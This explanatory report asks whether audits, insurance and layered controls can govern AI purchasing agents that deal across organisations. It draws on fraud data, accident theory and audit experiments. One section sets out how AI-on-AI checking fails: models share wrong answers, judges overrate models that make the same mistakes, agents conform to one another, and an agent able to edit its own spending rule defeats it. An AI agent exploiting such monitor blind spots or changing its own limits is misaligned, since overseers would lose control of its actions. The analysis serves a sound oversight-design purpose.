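# Can audits, insurance and layered controls govern AI agents that work across organisations?

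## How do organisations control risk from parts that can fail?

Every organisation depends on people, machines and suppliers that sometimes fail. An employee mistypes an order or steals, a machine breaks down, a supplier ships the wrong goods. Managers cannot prevent every failure, so they try to make failures rarer and less damaging. They mostly use five tools: management processes (who may do what, and who checks), records, audits, compliance with legal duties, and insurance.

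Much of the way organisations control this risk is called internal control. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the federal government for Congress. Its *An Introduction to Internal Control* defines internal control as the rules, processes and procedures an organisation uses to run efficiently, report accurately and obey the law. Under GAO's fuller rulebook, *Federal Internal Control Standards*, a manager who has found a risk can accept it, avoid it by stopping the activity, reduce it, or share it with someone else, for instance by insuring.

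Organisations reduce risk with controls, which are measures that prevent a failure, detect it or limit its damage. GAO wants managers to look for preventive controls first, because they are generally the most cost-effective, and then to add detective controls, which help only if someone acts on the alarm in time. Unlike a control, insurance does nothing about the failure itself, but it pays for some of the loss.

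### A clerk buys $15,000 of equipment

A purchasing clerk might order ten laptops at $1,500 each. The clerk could make an honest mistake, such as choosing the wrong model or typing an extra zero, or could act dishonestly by ordering from a cousin or from a supplier that does not exist.

Suppose a clerk may commit up to $5,000 alone. The purchasing software ties that limit to the clerk's login and blocks a $15,000 order. GAO regards this kind of authorisation as the principal means of ensuring that only valid transactions are started. The limit caps any single mistaken order at $5,000, but the clerk can still place three orders of $5,000. Companies can tolerate this partly because someone in the office tends to notice three odd orders from the same person in a week.

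An order above the limit goes to a manager, who checks whether ten laptops are needed and then approves or refuses. This is part of segregation of duties, which means splitting a transaction so that no single person controls all of it. GAO separates four jobs: authorising the purchase, processing and recording it, reviewing it, and handling the goods. Under the University System of Georgia's *Business Procedures Manual*, no employee may issue the order, match the delivery and the invoice to it, and also authorise the payment.

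The split makes it hard for a lone clerk to steal, and it catches honest mistakes because a second person sees the order. It fails when the two people collude, and collusion is common among the frauds that investigators see. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), draws on 2,402 usable answers from examiners asked to describe the largest insider fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Of the 2,054 cases in its breakdown by number of perpetrators, 1,004 had more than one. The median loss was $55,000 with a single perpetrator and $324,000 with three or more. The cases are not a random sample, because each examiner described only their largest, and some of the gap in losses may exist because big frauds need more people.

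When the laptops arrive, a third person counts them and signs. Before paying the invoice, the accounts office performs a three-way match, comparing the purchase order (what the company ordered, and at what price), the receiving document (what arrived) and the invoice (what the supplier is charging). Under the procedure in the University of Texas at El Paso's *Three-Way Match Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, a mismatch sends the payment voucher to an exceptions folder, and payment stops until the documents agree. So if the supplier ships eight laptops and bills for ten, the accounts office finds the error before paying.

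Three-way matching works less well for purchases that nobody can count. Rockefeller University's *Two-Way and Three-Way Matches* lists consulting, repairs and gene-sequencing data among the purchases that have no receiving report. Staff can compare only the order and the invoice, neither of which shows that anyone did the work.

All of this leaves a trail in the ledger, the company's running record of its transactions. The other tools depend on the ledger and the documents behind it, though the ledger stops nothing by itself. The software cannot enforce a limit without a record of the clerk's authority, the accounts office cannot match documents that nobody kept, and an auditor who arrives in March has little except the records to show what happened in November. GAO's tests for such records are completeness (every transaction is there), accuracy, and validity (every recorded transaction really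 happened). In 39% of ACFE's fraud cases the perpetrator created false paper documents, in 28% false electronic ones, and only 11% involved no concealment. The frequency of falsified records is a good reason to keep the person who makes purchases from handling the accounting records.

Months later, the company's internal auditors may review the purchase. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe internal audit as independent assurance about an organisation's governance, risk management and controls. The audit function reports directly to the board and, by design, has unrestricted access to internal information. Its staff test the purchasing process more than individual purchases. The University of Toledo's audit checklist, for example, includes checking whether quantities and prices agree across the order, the receiving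 report and the invoice, and whether computer routines do the matching automatically. Auditors choose their subjects by risk, under a plan that the board approves, so they may never examine this laptop purchase. If they do, they can detect problems after the fact, and the possibility of an audit also discourages the clerk from misconduct beforehand.

An outside auditor examines the company's financial statements as a whole, where $15,000 would rarely matter. GAO (2026) added several duties to its manual for financial audits, including checking that the statements did not change between the date of the auditor's report and its release, and evaluating whether they are consistent from one period to the next. Neither check would find a missing laptop. In ACFE's cases, internal audit was the first to detect 15% of the frauds, and external audit roughly 2%.

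Legal duties work mostly by deterrence. Employers in ACFE's fraud cases dismissed 68% of the perpetrators, sued in 25% of cases and referred 54% to law enforcement. Of the referrals, 72% ended in a conviction, including guilty pleas. Companies have legal duties too, and 11% of the organisations that suffered theft or misuse of their assets were also fined. The law does poorly at recovering money, as 56% of the victims recovered nothing.

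Organisations can also insure against theft by employees. Under the standard wording in Liberty Mutual's *Commercial Crime Policy* (2016), the insurer pays for loss that results directly from theft by an employee, acting alone or with others. The policy that Zurich sold to the State of Ohio for 2022–23 had a limit of $500,000 and a deductible of $5,000 per occurrence, so on those terms the insurer would pay $10,000 for a $15,000 theft. Because the basic cover is for theft, it does not pay for honest mistakes. PropertyCasualty360's *Fidelity Amendatory Endorsements* (2008), from the insurance trade press, describes an optional addition for "faithful performance" of an employee's duties, and Ohio's policy included a version of it.

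The insurer also wants proof. Liberty Mutual's policyholder must produce all pertinent records and a detailed, sworn proof of loss within 120 days, and the insurer may audit the books for up to three years after the policy ends. If the only evidence of a theft is that the stock figures do not add up, the insurer does not pay. (Whether the prospect of payment makes a company careless is a separate matter, and a disputed one.)

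### What the tools assume about the clerk

| Tool | In the clerk's case | Effect on the loss | What it assumes about the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management processes | Spending limit | Prevents large losses, limits small ones | One lasting login, and few enough orders for someone to notice a pattern |
| | Second person's approval | Prevents, and detects slips | Requests come slowly enough to read; clerk and approver judge independently |
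| | Three-way match | Detects errors and prevents payment | The clerk cannot produce all three documents |
| Records | Ledger | Lets others detect | Each entry leads back to one identifiable person |
| Audits | Internal audit | Detects, and deters | The clerk will work next month much as last month |
| | Outside audit | Detects large misstatements | Damage builds up slowly enough for a yearly check |
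| Compliance | Dismissal, lawsuit, prosecution | Deters, sometimes recovers money | A job, savings and liberty to lose |
| Insurance | Crime policy | Pays | A human employee whose theft the company can prove |

The clerk in the last column has a lasting identity, works at human speed and has something to lose. Few of the people who designed these tools probably saw these traits as assumptions, because every clerk had them. Insurance forms come closest to stating them. PropertyCasualty360's *Fidelity Amendatory Endorsements Part I* (2024) describes an endorsement that extends the word "employee" to any business partner who is a "natural person", the legal term for a human being.

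The speed at which damage builds up matters because these controls can take a long time to detect a problem. The typical fraud in ACFE's collection ran for 12 months before anyone detected it. The typical loss was $9,400 a month, which a company can usually survive for a year. The same delay would be much harder to withstand if a clerk could place a thousand orders an hour.

The table leaves out tips, which are the most common way of catching fraud. Tips exposed the fraud in 43% of ACFE's cases, nearly three times the share of the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and customers and vendors supplied most of the rest. So much of the protection comes from people near the clerk who notice something odd and report it.

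The limit, the approval and the match are together what engineers and risk managers call layered controls, arranged so that one may catch what another misses. Each layer adds less protection if a single cause could defeat several of them at once.

### Who runs, who oversees, who audits

Somebody has to be responsible for each of these tools, and organisations usually divide the work into "three lines". The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, set out its 2020 revision of this scheme in *The Three Lines Model*.

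The first line is the people who run the process and carry its risk: the clerk, the approving manager, the storeroom and the accounts office. The second line helps them manage the risk and challenges how they do it. It includes a compliance officer who proposes the $5,000 limit and follows up the exceptions. Both lines are part of management. Internal audit, the third line, answers to the board and takes no part in management's decisions. If internal auditors had designed the spending limit, someone else would have to audit it.

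The IIA's argument for internal audit, the third line, begins with the owners, who are two steps away from what happens in their company. They entrust it to a board, which meets a few times a year and delegates to managers. The board can get some comfort from asking the managers, but they may be biased or mistaken about their own work. The argument is sensible, though the IIA openly wants boards to regard internal audit as indispensable. It also only explains why a board would want auditors and doesn't establish how much they achieve.

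### When the clerk is software

An AI agent is a system built on a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) that plans and takes actions, such as placing orders or changing files, with little or no human review of each step. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report by Australia's Gradient Institute for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents by the loop in which they work. The agent plans a step, acts through the software tools available to it, takes in the result and repeats the process.

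An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and its deployer is the organisation that puts it to work. If the company uses an agent to buy its laptops, the company is both principal and deployer.

Such an agent can have a login and a spending limit, and a human can approve its larger orders. Reid and colleagues expect several of the old practices to carry over, including narrow permissions, separated duties and audit trails. But the agent may lack all three of the clerk's properties. Reid and colleagues also point out that agents act faster than people can intervene, that one flawed design can run as many identical copies, that an agent's identity may be short-lived, and that dismissal and liability do not deter it.

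The other difficulty is the organisational boundary, the limit of what one organisation can decide, inspect and stop on its own authority. The laptop purchase crossed the boundary between the company and its counterparty (the other side in a dealing), the supplier. The company saw the supplier's invoice but not its books, and it could withhold payment but not discipline the supplier's staff. If the supplier also uses an agent, the two agents may settle price, quantity and delivery in seconds, each under its own principal's controls, with nobody in charge of the whole exchange.

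How bad this is depends on what rules the two sides share. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that any two agents have in common. Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent, as in a company's internal claims-processing system, and can change or stop any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations accept shared rules, set by mutual agreement or by a marketplace operator, and each controls only its own agents. Open environments, such as the public internet, have no common authority. Agents there have to treat each other as untrustworthy by default, and any order comes from standards that participants adopt voluntarily.

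Reid and colleagues argue that an organisation enters the second or third setting when it decides where to deploy its agents. As of mid-2026, the companies they consulted had mostly been cautious, deploying agents that helped their own staff or narrow customer-service agents under strict limits. But consumers' agents had begun to use those customer services, so a company may end up dealing with strangers' agents without having decided to.

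Organisations developed audits, insurance and layered controls to manage people who act slowly, can be identified and can lose their jobs, and whose records the organisation can inspect. The question is whether these methods can also govern AI agents that deal with other organisations' agents, systems and customers, where no single organisation can see or stop everything that happens.

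## When do extra layers reduce risk, and when do they fail together?

The clerk's spending limit, the manager's approval and the three-way match can each let a bad laptop order through, but the order does harm only if it gets through all three. How much the three layers reduce risk depends on whether an order that gets through one is more likely to get through the others.

### Holes that line up

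The standard picture of layered controls comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. Larouzee and Le Coze recount in *Good and bad reasons* (2020) that he became interested in error after absent-mindedly spooning cat food into a teapot, and later studied error in nuclear plants.

Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compared each defence to a slice of Swiss cheese. Some slices are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns. Others are procedures or people, such as pilots and surgeons. Every slice has holes, which keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice normally causes no harm. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through.

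Reason traced the holes to two sources. Active failures are slips and rule-breaking by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually brief. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and procedure-writers build in, often years earlier. A manager who approves the clerk's order without reading it commits an active failure, while a company that sends that manager 300 orders a day has created a latent condition. The distinction is useful because a company can look for latent conditions before anything goes wrong, but can rarely predict who will slip and how.

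The numbers behind this come mostly from nuclear power. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) uses an industry analysis of 180 significant events in 1983–84, which listed 387 root causes. At least 92% were man-made, but operators had initiated only about 8%. Most of the rest began in maintenance or management. These figures call for some caution, because investigators who trace causes further back will nearly always find a manager's decision. Reason later worried that the search for distant causes had gone too far.

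According to Larouzee and Le Coze, the safety researchers Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker objected that the model is too linear. Someone using it may inspect each slice without asking how the slices affect one another. Nancy Leveson, another safety researcher, objected that the model assumes the barriers are independent and treats the alignment of their holes as partly a matter of chance. Other critics found it too vague to use because it doesn't specify what a company's own slices and holes are.

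There is some evidence for the charge of vagueness. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 healthcare quality and safety professionals who said they knew the model well. Asked how to make a system safer, 89% chose plugging a hole but only 32% chose adding a slice, which is odd for a model about layers. (They were volunteers, and probably keener on the subject than most.)

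Reason replied that the model was never meant to be a theory that an experiment could refute. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, defends it more aggressively against Leveson's criticism that it is a relabelled row of dominoes, in which each failure knocks over the next. Hopkins argues that in Reason's model the second barrier normally holds when the first one fails, and that independent barriers will almost never all fail together. But Hopkins concedes that real barriers often depend on each other. On this view, major accidents happen because barriers that everyone believed in were not there, and the explanation may be a small number of organisational causes.

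Hopkins is right about the dominoes, but the concession matters more than the defence to anyone deciding how many layers to use. The image of drifting holes can lead people to treat each layer's failure as separate bad luck, and some of Reason's own cases look nothing like that. In Reason's account of Chernobyl, the plan for a single test required operators to switch off the emergency core cooling, and they later disabled the remaining defences as they struggled with an unstable reactor. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several controls at once.

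### Can a safeguard cause an accident?

The sociologist Charles Perrow went further and argued that more safeguards can make some systems more dangerous. He developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. It rests on two properties, which Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* defines. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in unfamiliar, unplanned or invisible ways. Tight coupling means that there is no slack, so a change in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene. Perrow held that a system with a lot of both will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its managers are. He called such accidents "normal" because he thought they were inevitable, though they may still be rare.

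Each safeguard is another part that can interact with the others, so precautions can add complexity and create new categories of accident, as Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents*. Chernobyl is again the example, because the fatal test was of a new safety system. Reason saw a related problem in how elaborate defences make a system opaque to the people running it. They work at some distance from the process and spend most of their time watching for readings outside the normal range.

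The main reply came from a group around Todd La Porte at Berkeley, who studied organisations that seemed to do hazardous work safely. They examined the US air traffic control system, a Californian electricity company's power generation, and two nuclear aircraft carriers. All of them did complex work under time pressure, with very few errors and almost no catastrophes.

These organisations stood out less for their extra barriers than for relying on people to adjust to events, whereas most managers try to stamp out variation in how people work. Reason reports that authority followed rank in quiet periods but passed to whoever had the relevant skill when the pace rose. When one air traffic controller had too many aircraft on the screen, colleagues gathered round, silently pointed at the danger spots, and left once the load eased. Reason says these organisations also expected to fail, so they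 constantly rehearsed familiar failures and tried to imagine new ones.

This probably does not refute Perrow. The researchers set out to study successes, and several years without a catastrophe is about what we would expect if catastrophes are inevitable but rare. But that rarity also makes Perrow's claim hard to test, since any safe decade can be put down to luck. *Beyond Normal Accidents* criticises both schools and calls Perrow's unnecessarily pessimistic about what engineers can do.

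A company can learn from this dispute without settling it. Air traffic controllers could rescue a colleague because they could see the screen and had a few seconds to act. If a purchasing agent places an order, receives a confirmation and pays within two seconds, nobody has a chance to intervene. Adding a third automatic check within those two seconds does not give anyone that chance. Holding each order for an hour before sending it might, but the company would lose some of the speed it wanted from the agent.

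### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose 100,000 orders each contain an error, and each control misses 10% of the errors that reach it. If the controls fail independently, their miss rates multiply, so three controls together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of the errors and let through 100 bad orders.

Now suppose that a fifth of each control's misses have one cause in common. Perhaps all three controls rely on the same supplier database, and the database is sometimes wrong. Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model for this, where beta is the share of a component's failures that comes from a cause common to all the components. Here beta is 0.2, so each control's 10% splits into 2% from the shared cause and 8% from causes of its own. The shared cause defeats all three controls at once, and the separate causes still have to coincide:

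0.02 + 0.08³ = 0.0205, or about 2.05%

That is about 2,050 bad orders instead of 100, from controls that look exactly as good as before when anyone tests them one at a time. (The formula simplifies slightly, but the exact calculation also rounds to 2.05%.)

| Controls in a row, each missing 10% | Errors that get through, no shared cause | Errors that get through, beta of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
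| 2 | 1,000 | 2,640 |
| 3 | 100 | 2,051 |
| 4 | 10 | 2,004 |

When controls share a cause of failure, the second is still well worth having. The fourth stops only 47 more errors, and adding more controls of this type would never bring the total below 2,000.

A fourth control does far better if its misses are unrelated to those of the other three. If it also missed 10%, it would cut the 2,051 errors to about 205. Even if it missed half, it would cut them to about 1,026. A company should therefore usually choose a mediocre check with unrelated misses over a good one that shares the old weakness.

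Small overlaps matter too. With a beta of only 0.01, three controls let through 197 errors, nearly double the independent figure.

The model is crude because it assumes that the shared cause always defeats every layer, when in practice it may defeat only two out of three. Companies also seldom know their beta, which is a harder problem. The numbers here are invented to show the mechanism.

### When one language model checks another

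The cheapest way to supervise an AI agent is with another AI. One model drafts an order, a second reviews it, and perhaps a third checks the review. Whether these count as three layers depends on how often the models fail on the same orders.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard.

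When two models both answered a Helm question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random guessing among them would have produced 33% agreement. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, models agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Relative to chance, the overlap was therefore stronger on Hugging Face, the larger leaderboard. The 60% figure comes from the 71 models on Helm, though people often apply it to all of the roughly 350 models, as Reid and colleagues do.

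The earlier paper *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found the same thing in a more extreme form. In it, 37 models all failed on the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. All 37 gave the same wrong answer on one of these questions, and 36 gave the same wrong answer on each of six others.

Better models do not seem to solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. They also cite a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues, which used a different measure and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The models in both studies are well behind those of late 2026. If the trend has continued, today's models share more of their errors.

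There are two reasons to be cautious about the 60%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated test-takers would choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. Also, if the answer key contains mistakes, two models that both answer correctly will be counted as sharing an error. This could explain part of the trend with accuracy, because key mistakes make up a larger share of a model's recorded errors when it makes fewer real ones.

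The 60% applies only to questions that both models get wrong, so it is neither a beta nor the share of errors that a checker lets through. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, and the checker works out its own answer to each question and raises an alarm if the two differ. The checker might get 50 of the questions right, exposing the agent's errors on those. Of the 50 it gets wrong, 60% match the agent's answer, so 30 errors pass without an alarm. If the wrong answers had matched only by chance, about 17 would have passed. The checker is still useful, but it misses more errors than its designers would expect if they assumed the two models' mistakes were unrelated, and a second model appears to have confirmed the errors it misses.

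Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges of other models' answers. They used the answers of each company's most accurate model on Helm as the answer key and scored the other models against it. Every judge overrated less accurate models, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. Judges also underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves. A company that uses a cheap model to check an expensive one should therefore expect false alarms as well as misses.

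Real checking differs from a multiple-choice test and may be easier. A model can confirm that an order says ten laptops without being able to choose the laptops itself. But the reviewer usually sees the first model's answer, which can make the check less reliable. Reid and colleagues describe a "conformity bias" in which models trained to be agreeable to users also tend to go along with the apparent consensus in a group of agents. They also report a study by Barrak of agents arranged as a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

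### Giving layers different ways to fail

Using a different company's model as the checker removes some of the overlap in errors, but not most of it. In the statistical analysis by Kim and colleagues, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often on Helm than two from different companies. On the Hugging Face questions, a shared company and a shared architecture together added about 14 points. Most of the overlap therefore seems to come from things that all language models have in common.

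How the checker works can matter as much as who built it. Reid and colleagues suggest that each agent should answer before it sees the others' answers, and that the order in which agents contribute should vary. They also suggest giving agents different prompts, or adding an agent whose job is to dissent. These measures require few resources, but they mainly reduce agents' tendency to conform to one another. Two models that have learned the same falsehood will still repeat it when they answer separately.

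A fixed rule can still work when a language model has been misled. For example, purchasing software that blocks any order above $5,000 checks only the amount, so neither a supplier's misleading message nor the agent's reasons can change the result. The rule has gaps, such as allowing three separate orders of $5,000, but a language model's misunderstanding does not make those gaps larger. The rule loses this advantage if the agent can edit it or supplies the figures it tests.

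Physical limits are harder still to get round. A storeroom with space for 50 laptops cannot take in 500, whatever order the agent has recorded, although the company may already have paid for them. The storeroom count is valuable for a similar reason, because the person looking at the boxes gets information that did not pass through the agent, the supplier's website or the invoice. By contrast, three different models that all read the same false web page provide only one layer of protection against that error.

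People probably fail differently from models, but the evidence is indirect. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do. A human reviewer adds much less protection if they see only the agent's summary of what it did, because they then depend on the agent for the facts and will tend to be wrong about the same orders.

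A company can test for all of this internally. It could put 1,000 deliberately faulty orders through three controls and compare the number that get past all three with the number expected if the controls failed independently. If each control misses 100 and one order gets past all three, the controls are close to independent. If 20 get through, the controls share a weakness, and the company should find it before paying for a fourth control. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend checking each pairing of model and judge against known correct answers.

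The test is much harder to run across an organisational boundary. The buyer can send its own faulty orders through its own controls, but it cannot put them through the supplier's, and it may not know which model the supplier uses. If both companies' agents run on the same model, the two sets of controls may have a common weakness that neither company can measure. (Insurers have a version of this worry, since one model's failure could produce claims from many policyholders at once.)

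## Do audits and inspections make organisations safer?

A buyer that cannot test its supplier's controls can ask for an audit, in which someone who isn't responsible for the controls checks whether they exist and work. An inspection is similar, but a government official usually carries it out and can impose a fine. In both cases the buyer relies on someone else's report, which helps only if the report is accurate or if the prospect of being examined makes the supplier more careful.

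It is hard to tell from ordinary experience whether audits make organisations safer, because heavily audited organisations differ from others in many ways. Cautious companies may volunteer for audits, while regulators send inspectors to dangerous ones. The best studies avoid this problem by randomly assigning which audit each organisation gets. They cover factory pollution, workplace injuries and clinics, where researchers could measure results without relying on the auditors' reports.

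### Auditors who work for the polluter

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, set up yearly environmental audits for factories with high pollution potential. An audit firm visits the plant three times a year, measures the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules look strict on paper. Audit teams must renew their certification every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off an auditor whose reports prove inaccurate.

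But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants under this system paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors presumably did not take all the measurements they reported.

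The researchers then ran a two-year experiment with the regulator, covering all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
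- Engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

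Near the end, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors beforehand. The results were most striking for soot and other airborne particles, where auditors put 73% of these plants in a narrow band just under the legal limit and 7% above it. The colleges found 19% in that band and 59% above the limit.

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors joining the new scheme cannot explain the drop.

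Honest reports don't reduce pollution by themselves, so the researchers also measured pollution at the plants about six months after the last audits. Plants with reformed audits polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings are spread). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

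These two results are consistent because the plants that cut their pollution were mostly those far above the limit, which also faced the greatest risk of a severe penalty. In the regulator's records, pollution of more than ten times the limit led to a closure warning or a disconnected power supply over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, the figure was below 10%. Owners of plants slightly over the limit risked little from an accurate report, so most of them seem to have carried on as before.

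The finding about honesty is more secure than the one about pollution. Part of the difference in emissions comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping their readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Under either system, roughly 30% of the plants filed no audit report in a given year. The two-year period was also short, and the colleges might eventually start colluding with the auditors they check. Still, Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, so the benefits could exceed the costs even if these estimates are quite inaccurate.

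### More inspections, chosen at random

The same researchers also tested in Gujarat whether sending more inspectors would help. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that supported the work, describes 960 heavily polluting plants, of which 481 received extra government inspections. Each of the 481 got at least one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter. The regulator could not choose which plants got the extra visits.

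*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that an inspection programme raised compliance only slightly, even though plants in the programme were more than twice as likely to be inspected and to be cited for a violation. An agency that measured only inspections and citations might have judged the programme a success.

The researchers blame poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In the researchers' simulations, inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about pollution.

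Assigning auditors at random was useful in one Gujarat experiment because it stopped plants from hiring friendly ones. The other experiment chose which plants to inspect at random, which wasted many visits on plants with little to fix.

### Do inspected workplaces have fewer injuries?

California's safety inspectors used to choose some workplaces at random from high-injury industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that had not been inspected. Relative to the comparison group, injury rates fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Both estimates are imprecise, with plausible ranges of about 2% to 18% for injuries and about 8% to 51% for costs. The inspected firms did no worse on jobs, sales, credit ratings or survival.

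The paper's title slightly overstates its design. The agency chose the 409 workplaces at random, but the researchers could not tell which others had been eligible for selection, so they used uninspected firms in the same industry and region as the comparison group. In a review with the same title as the paper, CLEAR, an initiative of the US Department of Labor, rated the causal evidence as moderate for this reason. It accepted that the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, so the inspections probably explain at least part of the result.

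A bigger federal study, by the same researchers as the Californian one, used real lotteries. Each year, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates. When a local office could not visit every workplace on its list, software picked a random subset. The study compared workplaces that had been equally eligible for a visit in the lotteries from 2001 to 2010.

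The estimated effect of inspections on safety depends on the comparison used. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that funded the work, reports that among the 13,251 workplaces, serious injuries fell by 3% at those the lottery selected, or 4% at those inspectors actually visited. The researchers had committed to this measure in advance, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). But Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) report in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* that each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over five years.

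Most of the gap comes from workplaces that were not selected in the lottery but were inspected later anyway. By the end of the fourth year after the draw, inspectors had visited 78% of the selected workplaces and 28% of the others, so the lottery changed whether an inspection happened at only about half of the workplaces. Johnson and colleagues estimate the effect of selection at 3.5% in the online appendix. Dividing that by one half gives an effect of about 7% for an actual inspection, close to the published figure.

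The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size, because the larger estimate depends on more assumptions about the timing of visits. Employers also reported the injuries themselves, and they might report fewer after an inspection even if just as many occur. Leaving out every workplace that OSHA had ever cited for bad record-keeping made the estimated effect slightly larger, which is weak evidence against this explanation.

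Even the small estimate, which Arnold Ventures puts at 0.8 fewer serious injuries per inspection, would justify the visits. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, and the researchers' appendix puts the cost of one serious injury to workers, employers and everyone else at about $53,500. Preventing those injuries would save roughly $43,000 per inspection, before subtracting the cost of the inspection and whatever the employer spent on fixing hazards.

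However, Peto, Hoesly and colleagues (2016) found no significant effect on injuries or violations in *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program*. They randomly assigned 2,520 worksites to a warning letter, a letter and an inspection, or neither. The evaluation could rule out only very large benefits, such as a fall of more than 40% in injury rates after an inspection, so it could easily have missed an effect of 9%.

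Neither study gives much evidence on whether the threat of an inspection is enough on its own. Johnson and colleagues looked at workplaces just above the injury rate that put them on OSHA's list. These workplaces were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it, yet the ones that were not inspected had no fewer injuries. The researchers conclude that the threat had no effect. However, OSHA did not tell employers that they were on the list until an inspector arrived, and the cutoff usually changed from year to year, so employers could hardly respond to a threat they didn't know about. The Gujarat auditors, by contrast, knew that colleges would recheck a fifth of their readings.

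### Are certified workplaces safer?

Inspectors visit only a tiny fraction of workplaces. A company that wants to reassure its customers more often buys a certificate, which is a formal statement, usually based on an audit, that an organisation meets a standard. The main international standard for workplace safety used to be OHSAS 18001, which later became the basis for ISO 45001. OHSAS 18001 required a company to have certain processes and procedures for managing safety, but not to have a low injury rate.

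American workplaces with certified safety management systems seem to be safer. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, matched certification records from 1995 to 2016 with government injury data. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. After allowing for this, the researchers estimate that certification cut injury and illness cases by a further 20%.

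*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) also found that safety improved after certification at 211 American manufacturers. The gains were larger in firms whose operations were complex and tightly coupled, the two properties that Perrow argued make accidents inevitable. This is some evidence against the view that extra procedures backfire in such firms, although certification that prevents everyday injuries might do nothing to prevent rare disasters.

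Spanish data look much less encouraging. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a survey of 5,147 firms. Certified firms had fewer minor accidents (54 per 1,000 employees, against 62 at uncertified firms) and fewer serious ones (0.8 against 1.3), but neither difference was statistically significant. They had far more fatal accidents (0.59 against 0.05), and this difference was significant.

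Certification itself is unlikely to have caused deaths. It was more common in dangerous industries, and a simple comparison of averages does not correct for that. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues also suspect that many firms adopt such standards symbolically, to look respectable to customers and regulators, and change little about how they work. They cite a survey of 136 European businesses in which a better corporate image was among the top reasons for adopting a certified safety system.

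The American studies handle selection better, so they should probably count for more. But none of these studies assigned certificates at random, and a company that decides to get certified may also be taking safety more seriously in other ways.

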